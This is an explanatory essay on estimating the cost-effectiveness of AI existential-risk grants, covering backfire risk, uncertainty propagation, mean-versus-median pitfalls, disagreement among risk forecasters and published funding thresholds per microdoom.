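Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, included the possibility of harm in a model that it released in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. As Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains, an evaluator has to separate the chance that a project has any effect on the risk from the chances that this effect is good or bad. In microdooms, the calculation is:

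**expected microdooms averted = chance of any effect × (chance of benefit × size of benefit − chance of harm × size of harm)**

The two chances inside the brackets assume that the project has some effect, so they add up to 100%.

By default, a small AI misalignment project has a 96.4% chance of doing nothing. If it does have an effect, the chance of benefit is 70% and the chance of harm is 30%. The harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. For a project that averts 10 microdooms when it goes well, the defaults give:

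| Outcome | Chance | Effect | Contribution in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 96.4% | 0 | 0 |
| The project helps | 3.6% × 70% = 2.52% | averts 10 | +0.252 |
| The project backfires | 3.6% × 30% = 1.08% | adds 3 | −0.032 |
| Expected total | | | +0.220 |

The figure of 10 microdooms is illustrative, but it falls within the range of 1 to 55 that a user quoted for this project in *Rethink Priorities cross cause cost effectiveness model*, a discussion of the model. Readers could easily misread the size of the harm as a 30% increase in the total risk of extinction. Under that misreading, with a starting risk of 10%, a backfire would add 30,000 microdooms, and the project would add about 324 microdooms on average.

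The defaults are not findings, and a staff member told users to put "very little trust" in them because the team had struggled to agree on values and had decided not to endorse any. One user replied that many people would use the defaults anyway. Another asked why a multibillion-dollar version of the project was less likely to have any effect than the small one. Staff accepted that the larger project should perhaps have a higher chance of having an effect but a lower chance of that effect being good, since spending billions of dollars would probably change something, even if the result was unwelcome.

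The model also shows how hard it is to determine by simulation whether a project helps. Rethink Priorities ran it 150,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, a project might prevent a catastrophe, cause one or make no difference. When the team counted benefits far into the future, the average value of existential risk projects was positive in some sets of runs and negative in others, and stabilized only after billions of runs.

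The small project in the table helps to explain the swings. In a billion runs, it would prevent about 250 catastrophes and cause 32. If the runs were split into sets of 150,000, about 96% of the sets would contain neither kind, and in the rest a single caused catastrophe could make a good project look harmful.

### The break-even point

In the default project, harm takes away only about an eighth of the expected benefit, because harm is both less likely than benefit and much smaller. The result changes if the two can be equally large. Suppose a grant has a 70% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 30% chance of adding 10. Its expected value is:

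**0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 microdooms averted**

Holding the chances and the benefit fixed, the value depends on the size of the harm:

| Microdooms added if the grant backfires | Expected microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 23.3 | 0 |
| 50 | −8 |

The grant breaks even when the harm is about 23 microdooms, or 2.3 times the benefit. That ratio is the chance of benefit divided by the chance of harm, here 70/30. With odds of 90 to 10, the break-even harm would be nine times the benefit, and with odds of 55 to 45 it would be only 1.2 times the benefit. The chance that the grant does nothing doesn't affect the ratio, so a funder can work out whether a grant is worth making at all without estimating that chance.

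Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities includes several pairs of imagined projects that differ only in the chance that their effect is good. Each costs $100 million and has a 90% chance of affecting existential risk. If a project backfires, the harm is between 10% and 60% of the benefit it would have had if it succeeded. Duffy expressed the results in basis points per billion dollars:

| Risk reduced if the project succeeds | Expected reduction, 90% chance that the effect is good | Expected reduction, 55% chance that the effect is good |
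|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 3.5 |

Lowering the chance of a good effect from 90% to 55% roughly halves each project's value. None of the values could be negative, because in all twelve of Duffy's scenarios the chance of a good effect is at least 55% and the harm is never larger than the benefit. At 55%, a project's expected value is negative only if the harm is more than 1.2 times the benefit. Duffy lists both limits among the assumptions that favour existential risk work.

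### What a positive-only model leaves out

Many estimators leave out harm unintentionally. The steps for the imagined tool multiply probabilities and sizes that are all positive, so no inputs could make the result negative. The SoGive model can't produce a negative result either, because its whole range for the community's effect is above zero.

Such a model overstates the value of every grant that has some chance of doing harm. In the 70–30 example, the expected value is four microdooms, but an evaluator who counts a backfire as having no effect gets seven, and one who considers only what happens when the grant works gets ten. Widening the range of positive values doesn't help, because even the lowest value in it counts as a benefit.

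The error is also larger for riskier grants, so it can change which one a funder chooses. Take one grant with a 60% chance of averting 20 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 20, and another with a 95% chance of averting eight and a 5% chance of adding eight:

| Grant | Estimate with harm counted as zero | Estimate with harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 12 | 4 |
| Safer | 7.6 | 7.2 |

A positive-only model favours the riskier grant, which is actually worth little more than half as much as the safer one.

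A top-down estimate can include harm in the same way. In an earlier illustration, 2,000 people together removed 5,000 microdooms at a cost of $220,000 per microdoom. If there is a 20% chance that they instead added 5,000, their expected reduction falls to 3,000 microdooms and the cost rises to about $367,000 per microdoom.

After reading Dickens's objection, the student suggested a similar change to the calculator. Each doubling of the field would have a 90% chance of cutting AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, for an expected cut of 8%. Dickens was unsure about this, and thought people should first be able to explain why safety work has done harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Such an explanation would also improve the estimate. If the harm came from making products easier to sell, a 10% chance of harm is too high for a theorist and too low for someone who makes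 chatbots more helpful. Using the average for both would hide that difference, which is what a funder most needs to know.

### Funders who mind doing harm

Expected value gives equal weight to microdooms added and microdooms averted. Some funders would rather miss a chance to help than make things worse. If a funder counts added microdooms double, the 70–30 grant is worth 7 − 6, or one microdoom. If it counts them triple, the grant is worth 7 − 9, or −2 microdooms, and the funder should reject it.

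Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tested more formal versions of this attitude, which also penalise projects for making no difference. Even slight aversion of this kind made the riskier existential risk project worse than doing nothing, if the funder cared about catastrophes actually prevented or caused. A project with a smaller expected benefit but less chance of backfiring remained worthwhile at low levels of aversion, though not at moderate ones.

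A funder who most fears the worst outcomes has a reason to spend more on preventing extinction. Clatterbuck points out that such a funder should also pay closer attention to backfiring, because a project that backfires makes the worst outcome more likely.

Clatterbuck also ranked some kinds of AI work by how well they suit cautious funders, but warned that the ranking was speculative. Governance and evaluations, the category that includes the imagined tool, look fairly safe. A pause in AI development is riskier, because less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead. Designing AI systems that can act more independently looks worst, though its expected value could be high.

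### Adding harm to the imagined tool

Even a testing tool can do harm in more than one way, and the harm may need fewer steps than the benefit. The tool can help only if a developer or regulator adopts it and it is still in use when dangerous models arrive, and the chance of that is 3%. It can give false reassurance under the same conditions. But if the team publishes the tool's tasks, any developer can use them to train more capable models as soon as the tool works, and the chance that it works is 30%.

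Suppose that false reassurance raises the risk on the tool's route by 0.4%, and that publishing a working set of tasks adds 12 microdooms through faster progress. Like the tool's other inputs, these are invented:

| Effect | Calculation | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reveals dangers | 3% × 20,000 × 1% × 0.3 | 1.8 averted |
| The tool gives false reassurance | 3% × 20,000 × 0.4% × 0.3 | 0.72 added |
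| Developers train on the tasks | 30% × 12 × 0.3 | 1.08 added |
| Net effect | | 0 |

If the tool is used, it averts 200 microdooms by revealing dangers, before the counterfactual adjustment of 0.3. A harm of only 12 microdooms still matters a great deal, because it is ten times as likely as the benefit.

The team could keep the tasks private and share them only with developers and regulators that agree not to train on them. The grant would then avert 1.08 microdooms, at about $278,000 each. Other developers could not copy the tasks, so the chance of adoption would be 20% rather than 28%. With copying included, publication would avert 2.52 microdooms by revealing dangers but add about 2.09 through the two harms, for a net 0.43 averted. On these numbers the team should keep the tasks private, but publishing would have looked better if the calculation had left out the harms.

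## Carrying the uncertainty, and why estimates differ by factors of thousands

Whether the team should publish the tool's tasks depended on half a dozen invented numbers. An evaluator with real estimates would be only slightly better off, since few of them would be known to within a factor of two. Multiplying uncertain numbers usually gives a result more uncertain than any of them, and an evaluator can calculate by how much.

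### How errors multiply

Suppose an estimate is the product of five inputs, and the evaluator is 90% sure that each one lies in a range whose top is ten times its bottom. The range for the chance that a developer adopts the tool, for example, might be 5% to 50%.

Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, so the ranges are easier to combine on a logarithmic scale. Each range is one unit wide on this scale, because log₁₀(10) = 1. If the errors are independent and each input follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows the usual bell curve), the squares of the widths add up:

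**width of the combined range = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24**

Converted back from logarithms, the top of the combined range is 10^2.24 (about 170) times the bottom. The tool's benefit of 1.8 microdooms, before counting any harm, would then have a 90% range of about 0.14 to 24 microdooms.

Some evaluators instead multiply all the optimistic inputs together, then all the pessimistic ones. *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) calls this an interval-based approach. Here it gives a range spanning a factor of 100,000. That is far too wide for independent inputs, because some will be too high while others are too low. The chance that all five inputs lie above the top of their ranges is about one in three million.

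The wider range is correct if all five errors share a cause and always move together. An evaluator who is too hopeful about safety research in general may overrate the team, the chance of adoption and the developer's response to a bad test result. Even a weak correlation widens the combined range. It spans a factor of 1,000 if the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.2, and a factor of about 7,500 if the correlation is 0.5.

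When independent lognormal inputs are multiplied, the product always has a wider range, in proportional terms, than any of the inputs. NunoSempere reassures evaluators that multiplying many wide distributions will often produce a narrower one, but this is true only in comparison with the 100,000-fold range.

### Why the mean is above the median

If a grant is equally likely to avert 0.1 or 10 microdooms, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1, which is ten times the low outcome and a tenth of the high one. But the mean is 5.05, because the high outcome is 9 microdooms above that midpoint and the low one is only 0.9 below it.

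The same thing happens with any lognormal estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, then:

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

For the product of five inputs, σ is about 1.57, so the mean is 3.4 times the median. If 1.8 microdooms is the tool's median, the expected effect is about 6.1 microdooms.

An evaluator who enters a single best guess for each input therefore has to decide whether those guesses are medians or means. Multiplying five medians gives the median of the result, at least for lognormal inputs, while multiplying five means gives the mean if the inputs are independent. If the tool's inputs were means, its expected effect is 1.8 microdooms and its median effect is only 0.53. Multiplying the 1.8 by the correction factor of 3.4 would count the rare large successes twice.

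### Why the mean cost misleads

The gap between mean and median becomes enormous when an evaluator averages costs. NunoSempere's model of technical safety research, which the SoGive estimate comes from, reports its results both as dollars per basis point and as basis points per million dollars. The same simulation makes a $300,000 grant look worthless or worthwhile, depending on which average the funder uses:

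| Average | Published figure | Implied effect of $300,000, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $94 billion per basis point | 0.0003 |
| Median cost | $26.7 million per basis point | 1.1 |
| Mean risk reduction per dollar | 0.136 basis points per million dollars | 4.1 |

The mean cost is so high because the simulation sometimes draws a tiny value for how much risk the safety community has removed, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous cost. The published standard deviation is about 750 times the mean, which suggests that a few such runs account for nearly all of the $94 billion.

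Running the simulation for longer may not produce a stable mean cost. NunoSempere recommends a beta distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The model's 90% range for the risk removed is 0.01% to 2%, and a beta distribution with that range puts so much weight near zero that the true mean cost is infinite. If the model used one, the published mean depends on which extreme values the simulation happened to draw, and another set of runs could give a very different number.

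*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives a simpler example. A programme costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each. But the cost per life in the three cases is $10,000, $100 and about $50, and the mean of those is roughly $3,400. A donor who relied on that mean would think the programme 34 times as expensive as it is.

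A funder with a fixed budget that wants to avert as much risk as possible should use the mean risk reduction per dollar, because multiplying it by the budget gives the expected total. For technical safety research, the mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars corresponds to about $74,000 per microdoom, compared with a median of $267,000. The difference comes from the runs in which the field has done a great deal of good, so a funder who distrusts expected values that rest on such cases may still prefer the median.

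*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (EdoArad, 2023) shows that in a lognormal model, the mean of the inverse is e^(σ²) times the inverse of the mean, so the size of this error depends only on σ. With five inputs, the factor is about 12. The imagined tool would have a mean cost of $567,000 per microdoom, although spending on such tools would avert microdooms at an average rate of one per $49,000.

### When the cost is uncertain too

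The size of a grant is usually known in advance, but the price of what it buys may not be. A reader of EdoArad's post compared two charities that distribute malaria nets. One pays $1 per net, and the other will pay either $0.50 or $1.50, with equal probability. A $100 donation buys 100 nets from the first and an average of 133 from the second, although the average price is the same. The donor should again compare the mean effect per dollar.

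*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* originally recommended dividing the mean cost by the mean effect, until readers persuaded its author that this was wrong for a fixed budget. The method is still right for a funder that promises to finish a project whatever it costs. Suppose a tool averts one microdoom once complete, and is equally likely to cost $100,000 or $1.9 million. The mean effect per dollar is 5.3 microdooms per million dollars. But the funder can't buy more copies of the tool if the first turns out to be cheap, so it will pay $1 million on average for one microdoom.

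Averaging the ratio can even make a harmful project look beneficial. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of costing $100,000 and averting one microdoom, and a 50% chance of costing $10 million and adding two. The ratios are 10 and −0.2 microdooms averted per million dollars, which average 4.9. But the project adds half a microdoom on average, so no funder should commit to it.

Spreading the money over many grants reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a hundred tools have independent chances of success, their successes and failures will partly even out. But all hundred estimates may depend on the same guess about how much a good test lowers the risk. If that guess is ten times too high, every estimate will be ten times too high, and so will the total. Depending on a shared guess doesn't change the expected total, but it means a funder can't rely on a large portfolio to make the estimate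 accurate.

Health economists often avoid these ratios by plotting the chance that a treatment costs less than each possible price per unit of health gained. With five uncertain inputs and a median of $167,000 per microdoom, the imagined tool would have an 87% chance of costing less than $1 million per microdoom. But the plot doesn't show how much a project achieves when it succeeds. A grant with a 5% chance of averting 1,000 microdooms would look poor at any price, even though it would avert 50 on average.

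### Where a gap of 2,700 comes from

The logarithmic model values one more career in AI safety at about 50 microdooms, and the student's career calculator values it at 0.018. Both assume that risk falls each time the field's effort doubles, so we can put their inputs side by side:

| Input | Logarithmic model | Career calculator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per doubling of effort | 1.2 percentage points | 0.0375 percentage points | 32 |
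| One person's share of total effort | 1 in 350 | 1 in 8,800 | 25 |
| Counterfactual adjustment | None | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Microdooms per career | 50 | 0.018 | 2,700 |

The three ratios multiply to 2,700 because each difference raises the same model's estimate relative to the other's. If the two models' figures for one person's share of the field's effort were swapped, the estimates would differ by a factor of only about four. The student deliberately chose cautious inputs, so the differences were likely to compound rather than cancel out.

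Almost all of the factor of 32 comes from the starting risk. The calculator cuts a 0.75% risk by 5%, or 0.0375 percentage points, while the logarithmic model starts from a risk above 20%. If that risk is 25%, research produces nearly the same relative cut per doubling in both models.

The factor of 25 comes from two ways of measuring effort. The logarithmic model counts people, and adds one newcomer to a field of 350 equal contributors. The calculator counts quality-adjusted years, and its newcomer adds 1.7 years to a total of 15,000. That total is surprisingly large, because the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count would need to have worked an average of nearly 14 years each to reach it. If the field had always grown at the 40% a year implied by the 2022 and 2025 counts, it would have accumulated only about 3,800 years of work by 2025. The calculator's total makes more sense if it includes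 work that others will do before the newcomer's career ends, or research by people outside the count. If the total were 3,800 years instead, each career would be worth about four times as much.

Much of the two modellers' disagreement about effort is therefore about whom to count and up to what date, and they could probably reduce it by agreeing on both. The counterfactual adjustment is harder to estimate, but it can't explain much of the gap unless almost every newcomer is replaceable.

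The student had misattributed the calculator's starting risk of 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and posted a correction in May 2026 after a member of the group pointed out the error. Samotsvety had actually estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The member also found that a Samotsvety forecast of when AI would match human abilities was from 2023, not January 2026. The student couldn't work out where the 0.75% had come from, and had probably not double-checked it while using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find sources.

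The correction cuts the gap between the models from a factor of 2,700 to about 80. The student also warned that other numbers might be wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. That use is reasonable because some careful forecasters put the risk below 0.75%.

### How far estimates of the risk vary

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people predicted threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI, pandemics or other dangers. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and experts on AI gave it 3%.

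The same organisers later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%.

More recent figures also differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey between May and June 2026 in which experts gave separate answers for slow and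 rapid AI progress.

The table converts each estimate into microdooms per career by putting it into the student's calculator and leaving the other inputs alone:

| Who made the estimate | What AI causes | Probability | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.003 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.009 |
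| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | 0.05 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 0.07 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.12 |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Concerned members of the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.5 |
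| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 0.6 |
| Harvard audience before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 50% | 1.2 |

The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest, and individuals' estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a range from effectively zero to 99%.

Part of the spread comes from different definitions. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction. Their extinction figure also more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070.

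Estimates also depend on who is asked. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A February 2026 summit on existential risk also drew people who already thought the danger deserved their attention, and 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

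The mean and median of a single group's answers can also differ widely. For the 2023 question, the researchers' median was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A funder could get a result more than three times as large by using the mean instead of the median.

The wording of the question can affect estimates more than any of this, at least among people who haven't thought about the subject. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after they asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee suggested that wording affected tournament participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities,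 but nobody had tested this on them.

### Whether discussion or a track record can narrow the risk

Funders would benefit if the two sides of this dispute could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either side. Some participants blamed the format, in which large teams exchanged written comments on dozens of questions and replies could take a week.

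Lack of information may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. But the tournament's participants had months to read one another's arguments, so information alone is unlikely to end the disagreement.

Forecasters' track records so far give a funder little basis for choosing whose risk estimate to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that people's accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk.

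Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low risk estimates if those depended on slow progress. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because someone can correctly predict that AI will become powerful and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

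In the 2026 survey, experts' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Funders should know by 2030 whether progress was slow or rapid. That could settle this part of the dispute, removing a fivefold uncertainty without any new research on risk.

### Testing one input at a time

A sensitivity test shows which inputs most affect a particular grant's estimate. The evaluator changes one input to the bottom and then the top of its plausible range, holds the others fixed, and records the result. PBAC, the committee that advises Australia's government on which medicines to subsidise, asks applicants to present these results in a tornado diagram (*3A.9 Uncertainty analysis*). Each input gets a bar, with the longest at the top.

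For the imagined tool, leaving out the harms, the test might look like this. The range for the risk on the tool's route is a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38% at the bottom and a fifth of Samotsvety's 25% at the top. The other ranges are invented:

| Input | Range tested | Microdooms averted | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the tool's route | 0.076 to 5 percentage points | 0.07 to 4.5 | 66 |
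| Relative fall in that risk | 0.1% to 5% | 0.18 to 9 | 50 |
| Counterfactual adjustment | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 4.8 | 8 |
| The team builds a tool that works | 15% to 60% | 0.9 to 3.6 | 4 |
| A developer or regulator adopts it | 10% to 40% | 0.9 to 3.6 | 4 |
| It is still in use when needed | 25% to 90% | 0.9 to 3.2 | 3.6 |

If the funder will pay up to $1 million per microdoom, the $300,000 grant has to avert at least 0.3 microdooms. Only the top two inputs can each bring it below that level on their own. A funder who worries most about the team's competence may be focusing on the wrong risk, since even with half the chance of success, the grant would avert three times the required amount.

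The test can miss problems that arise when several inputs are low together. If the chances of success, adoption and continued use are all at the bottom of their ranges, the tool averts only 0.225 microdooms and the grant fails. PBAC therefore asks applicants to then change the influential inputs together. Evaluators can also vary every input at once in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values, as Rethink Priorities did.

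If the ranges in the table are 90% ranges and the errors are roughly lognormal and independent, the formula from the five-input example gives a combined range whose top is about 690 times its bottom. If the funder then watched the project until it knew that the tool worked, that a developer had adopted it and that it was in use when dangerous models arrived, the estimate would rise from 1.8 microdooms to 60. The range would still span a factor of about 440, because the steps that a funder can check most easily contribute little of the uncertainty.

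The real spread could be narrower if people who think AI is very dangerous also think that tests do little to reduce the danger. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the top two inputs, the original range shrinks from a factor of 690 to about 170.

Research into rival projects could reduce the uncertainty in the counterfactual adjustment. For career models, better estimates of how many people work in the field and how much work has already been done could remove much of the 25-fold disagreement about one person's share. Neither discussion nor forecasting records have so far resolved the disagreement about the starting risk.

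The relative fall in risk looks more promising than its place in the table suggests, because evaluators can split it into smaller questions. They could run several tests on the same models to see how often one finds a danger that the others miss. They could also check past releases to see how often developers responded to a bad result with a delay or new safeguards, and whether competitors went ahead anyway. The models in these cases would be less dangerous than the ones that matter most, so this evidence couldn't settle the figure. But if it narrowed the figure's range from a factor of 50 to a factor of 10, the range for the whole estimate would shrink from a factor of 690 to about 300. That would narrow the estimate more than learning how all three checkable steps turned out.

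## Checking the result against funders' thresholds

Even with a narrower range for a grant's cost per microdoom, a funder would still need a threshold to judge whether that cost is acceptable. The imagined tool averts risk at about $167,000 per microdoom before counting any harm, or $278,000 if we count the harm and the team keeps its tasks private. Funders and researchers have published figures that could serve as a threshold, but the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest, partly because they measure different things.

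### Three meanings of a price

NunoSempere points out that a dollar figure for risk can mean three things. The first is the value of the reduction to the people it protects. The second is a charity-equivalent price, at which reducing risk does as much good as the best global health charities. The third is the going rate, which is what a well-informed funder would have to pay for the cheapest reduction still available.

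An evaluator can put a dollar value on a microdoom by multiplying the expected deaths by the value of a life. American regulators use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules, so the 8,000 expected deaths in a microdoom come to about $80 billion. Counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States gives about $3.4 billion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use cost-benefit analysis to argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on concern for the far future.

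The charity-equivalent price is much lower, because the best health charities save lives for far less than regulators would pay. Nikola Jurkovic calculates it in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a life for about $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives costs $40 million. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore prefer AI safety work to malaria nets if it averts a microdoom for less than $40 million.

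This price depends on what else the donor would fund. In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared several causes, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. It estimated that a project averting 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or one microdoom for $6.7 million, would be about ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The two would therefore be equally cost-effective at tens of millions of dollars per microdoom, which is close to Jurkovic's figure. But Rethink Priorities also estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages were almost 60 times as cost-effective as the malaria charity. A donor who accepts its estimates of hens' welfare, and would otherwise fund those campaigns, should pay only about $1 million per microdoom.

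NunoSempere explains the going rate with headphones. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so nobody should pay $6,000 for a pair. NunoSempere suspects that many people have overvalued existential risk projects by making the equivalent mistake.

Suppose a funder has $10 million, adopts Jurkovic's $40 million as its limit and receives three proposals, each of which could use the whole sum:

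| Cost per microdoom | Microdooms averted for $10 million | Benefit at $40 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $167,000 | 60 | $2.4 billion |
| $2 million | 5 | $200 million |
| $30 million | 0.33 | $13 million |

All three projects pass, and the worst still seems to return more than it costs. But a funder who accepts it gives up almost 60 microdooms that the same money could avert elsewhere. Replacing $40 million with $80 billion would multiply the last column by 2,000 and leave the order unchanged. A funder averts the most risk by starting with the project that costs least per microdoom and working down the list until the money runs out. The cost per microdoom of the last project funded is the threshold a new proposal has to beat.

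A threshold can reflect what funders can afford or what survival is worth, and people who don't specify which can seem to disagree when both are right. Two readers did this after Linch Zhang's 2022 proposal for a fund that would pay up to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduced. One objected that $100 billion would then cut the risk by only one percentage point, and that the whole effective altruism movement probably had less money than that. The other replied that the same price implies $10 trillion to avoid certain extinction, which is a bargain for humanity.

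### Jones's calibration

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

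Jones then needs to know how much risk the money would remove. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

**remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × ½^(years of GDP spent)**

Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a fall of 2,500 microdooms. In a Stanford business school article on Jones's work, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at just over $310 billion. A full year's GDP is therefore about $31 trillion, and the average cost is $12.4 billion per microdoom.

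The first dollars spent are only slightly more cost-effective. Risk falls fastest at the start, at a rate of 0.5% × ln(2), or 0.35 percentage points, for spending equal to a year of GDP, which is $8.9 billion per microdoom. Jones also tries a range of values for each input. Even with the most favourable values for the risk, the removable share and the effectiveness of spending, the first microdoom costs about $340 million, or 2,000 times the imagined tool's price.

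Jones chose these inputs to study spending on a national scale, and had no data on how well such spending works. A smooth curve that covers a whole year's GDP also does not capture a few unusually cheap projects at the start. The calibration is therefore a poor guide to what a small grant should cost per unit of risk reduced.

Jones's model also gives less support to large public spending than Jones concludes. In the January 2025 draft, the best policy in the baseline case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. But the model measures the value of a life in single years of income and spending as a share of ten years' income, so it counts only a tenth of the money spent. If a life is worth about 120 years of income, averting one microdoom is worth roughly $3.7 billion to living Americans. The starting cost is $8.9 billion, so each dollar spent returns only 42 cents of benefit, and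 the country should spend nothing.

Spending becomes worthwhile again if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Giving weight to future generations, or to people in other countries, would also strengthen the case for spending.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from the ranges. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP a year, although it was zero in a third of the runs. In slides from August 2025 with the same averages, Jones calls $100 billion of spending straightforward to justify. That may well be true, but the model supports it only if we assume a higher risk or count more people's welfare.

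### Where the published thresholds come from

Zhang's thresholds are among the most widely used. In 2021, Zhang was comfortable funding projects at about $1 million per microdoom if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $3 million. At $10 million, Zhang leaned against funding a project immediately, but would pay for more research and perhaps for starting the project on a small scale. Zhang worked backwards to these figures from a project that funders used to reject but had come to support, then adjusted for Zhang's own optimism about the project and for the money that might later reach the field.

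Zhang did not name the project, so nobody else can check the calculation. In a September 2022 note added to *01% Fund* (2022), the proposal for a new fund, Zhang described the range as off the cuff and saw more reasons to raise it than to lower it. But Zhang also thought overspending did more harm than underspending, which was a reason to keep the limit low. Zhang worried most that other people would build on the numbers until they seemed better supported than they were. NunoSempere reports that the researcher Thomas Kwa has done something like this in an unpublished document that works backwards from Zhang's estimate.

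Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, written in autumn 2022, used a limit of $5 million per microdoom and a stricter one of $1 million. Both limits fall within Zhang's range, but Zhang was a colleague of the researcher who wrote *Speedrun*, so they probably don't count as independent support.

The researcher estimated that pilot projects to produce food during a nuclear winter would cost $2.6 million per microdoom, with a 70% range from $22,000 to $27 million. This estimate met one funding threshold but not the other. The simulation gave a different answer each time, so the researcher took the median of 11 runs after leaving out the negative ones. The researcher noted that the threshold was probably out of date because funding for the field had changed so much since the work began.

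Open Philanthropy's figure is far higher. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra said in an interview that it had estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $200 million per microdoom. Staff wanted to know whether a funder worried about the long-term future could spend a very large sum well. They studied research into faster responses to new pathogens because it looked reliable and could absorb the money. They considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

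A funder should therefore assume that it could probably always buy more risk reduction at a price of $200 million, and expect to pay much less. Even as a minimum standard, that price makes sense only if the funder gives some weight to future people, because $200 trillion spread over the 8 billion people alive today is $25,000 per life, five times what GiveWell's charities need to save one.

NunoSempere derived two thresholds for SoGive without starting from any particular project. For the ambitious one, NunoSempere imagines that funders spend all their money and remove all existential risk. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, they would pay $50,000 per microdoom. The full model uses ranges of $3 billion to $15 billion and 7% to 30%, and its mean is $54,000 per microdoom. NunoSempere thinks funders should be eager to take any opportunity this good.

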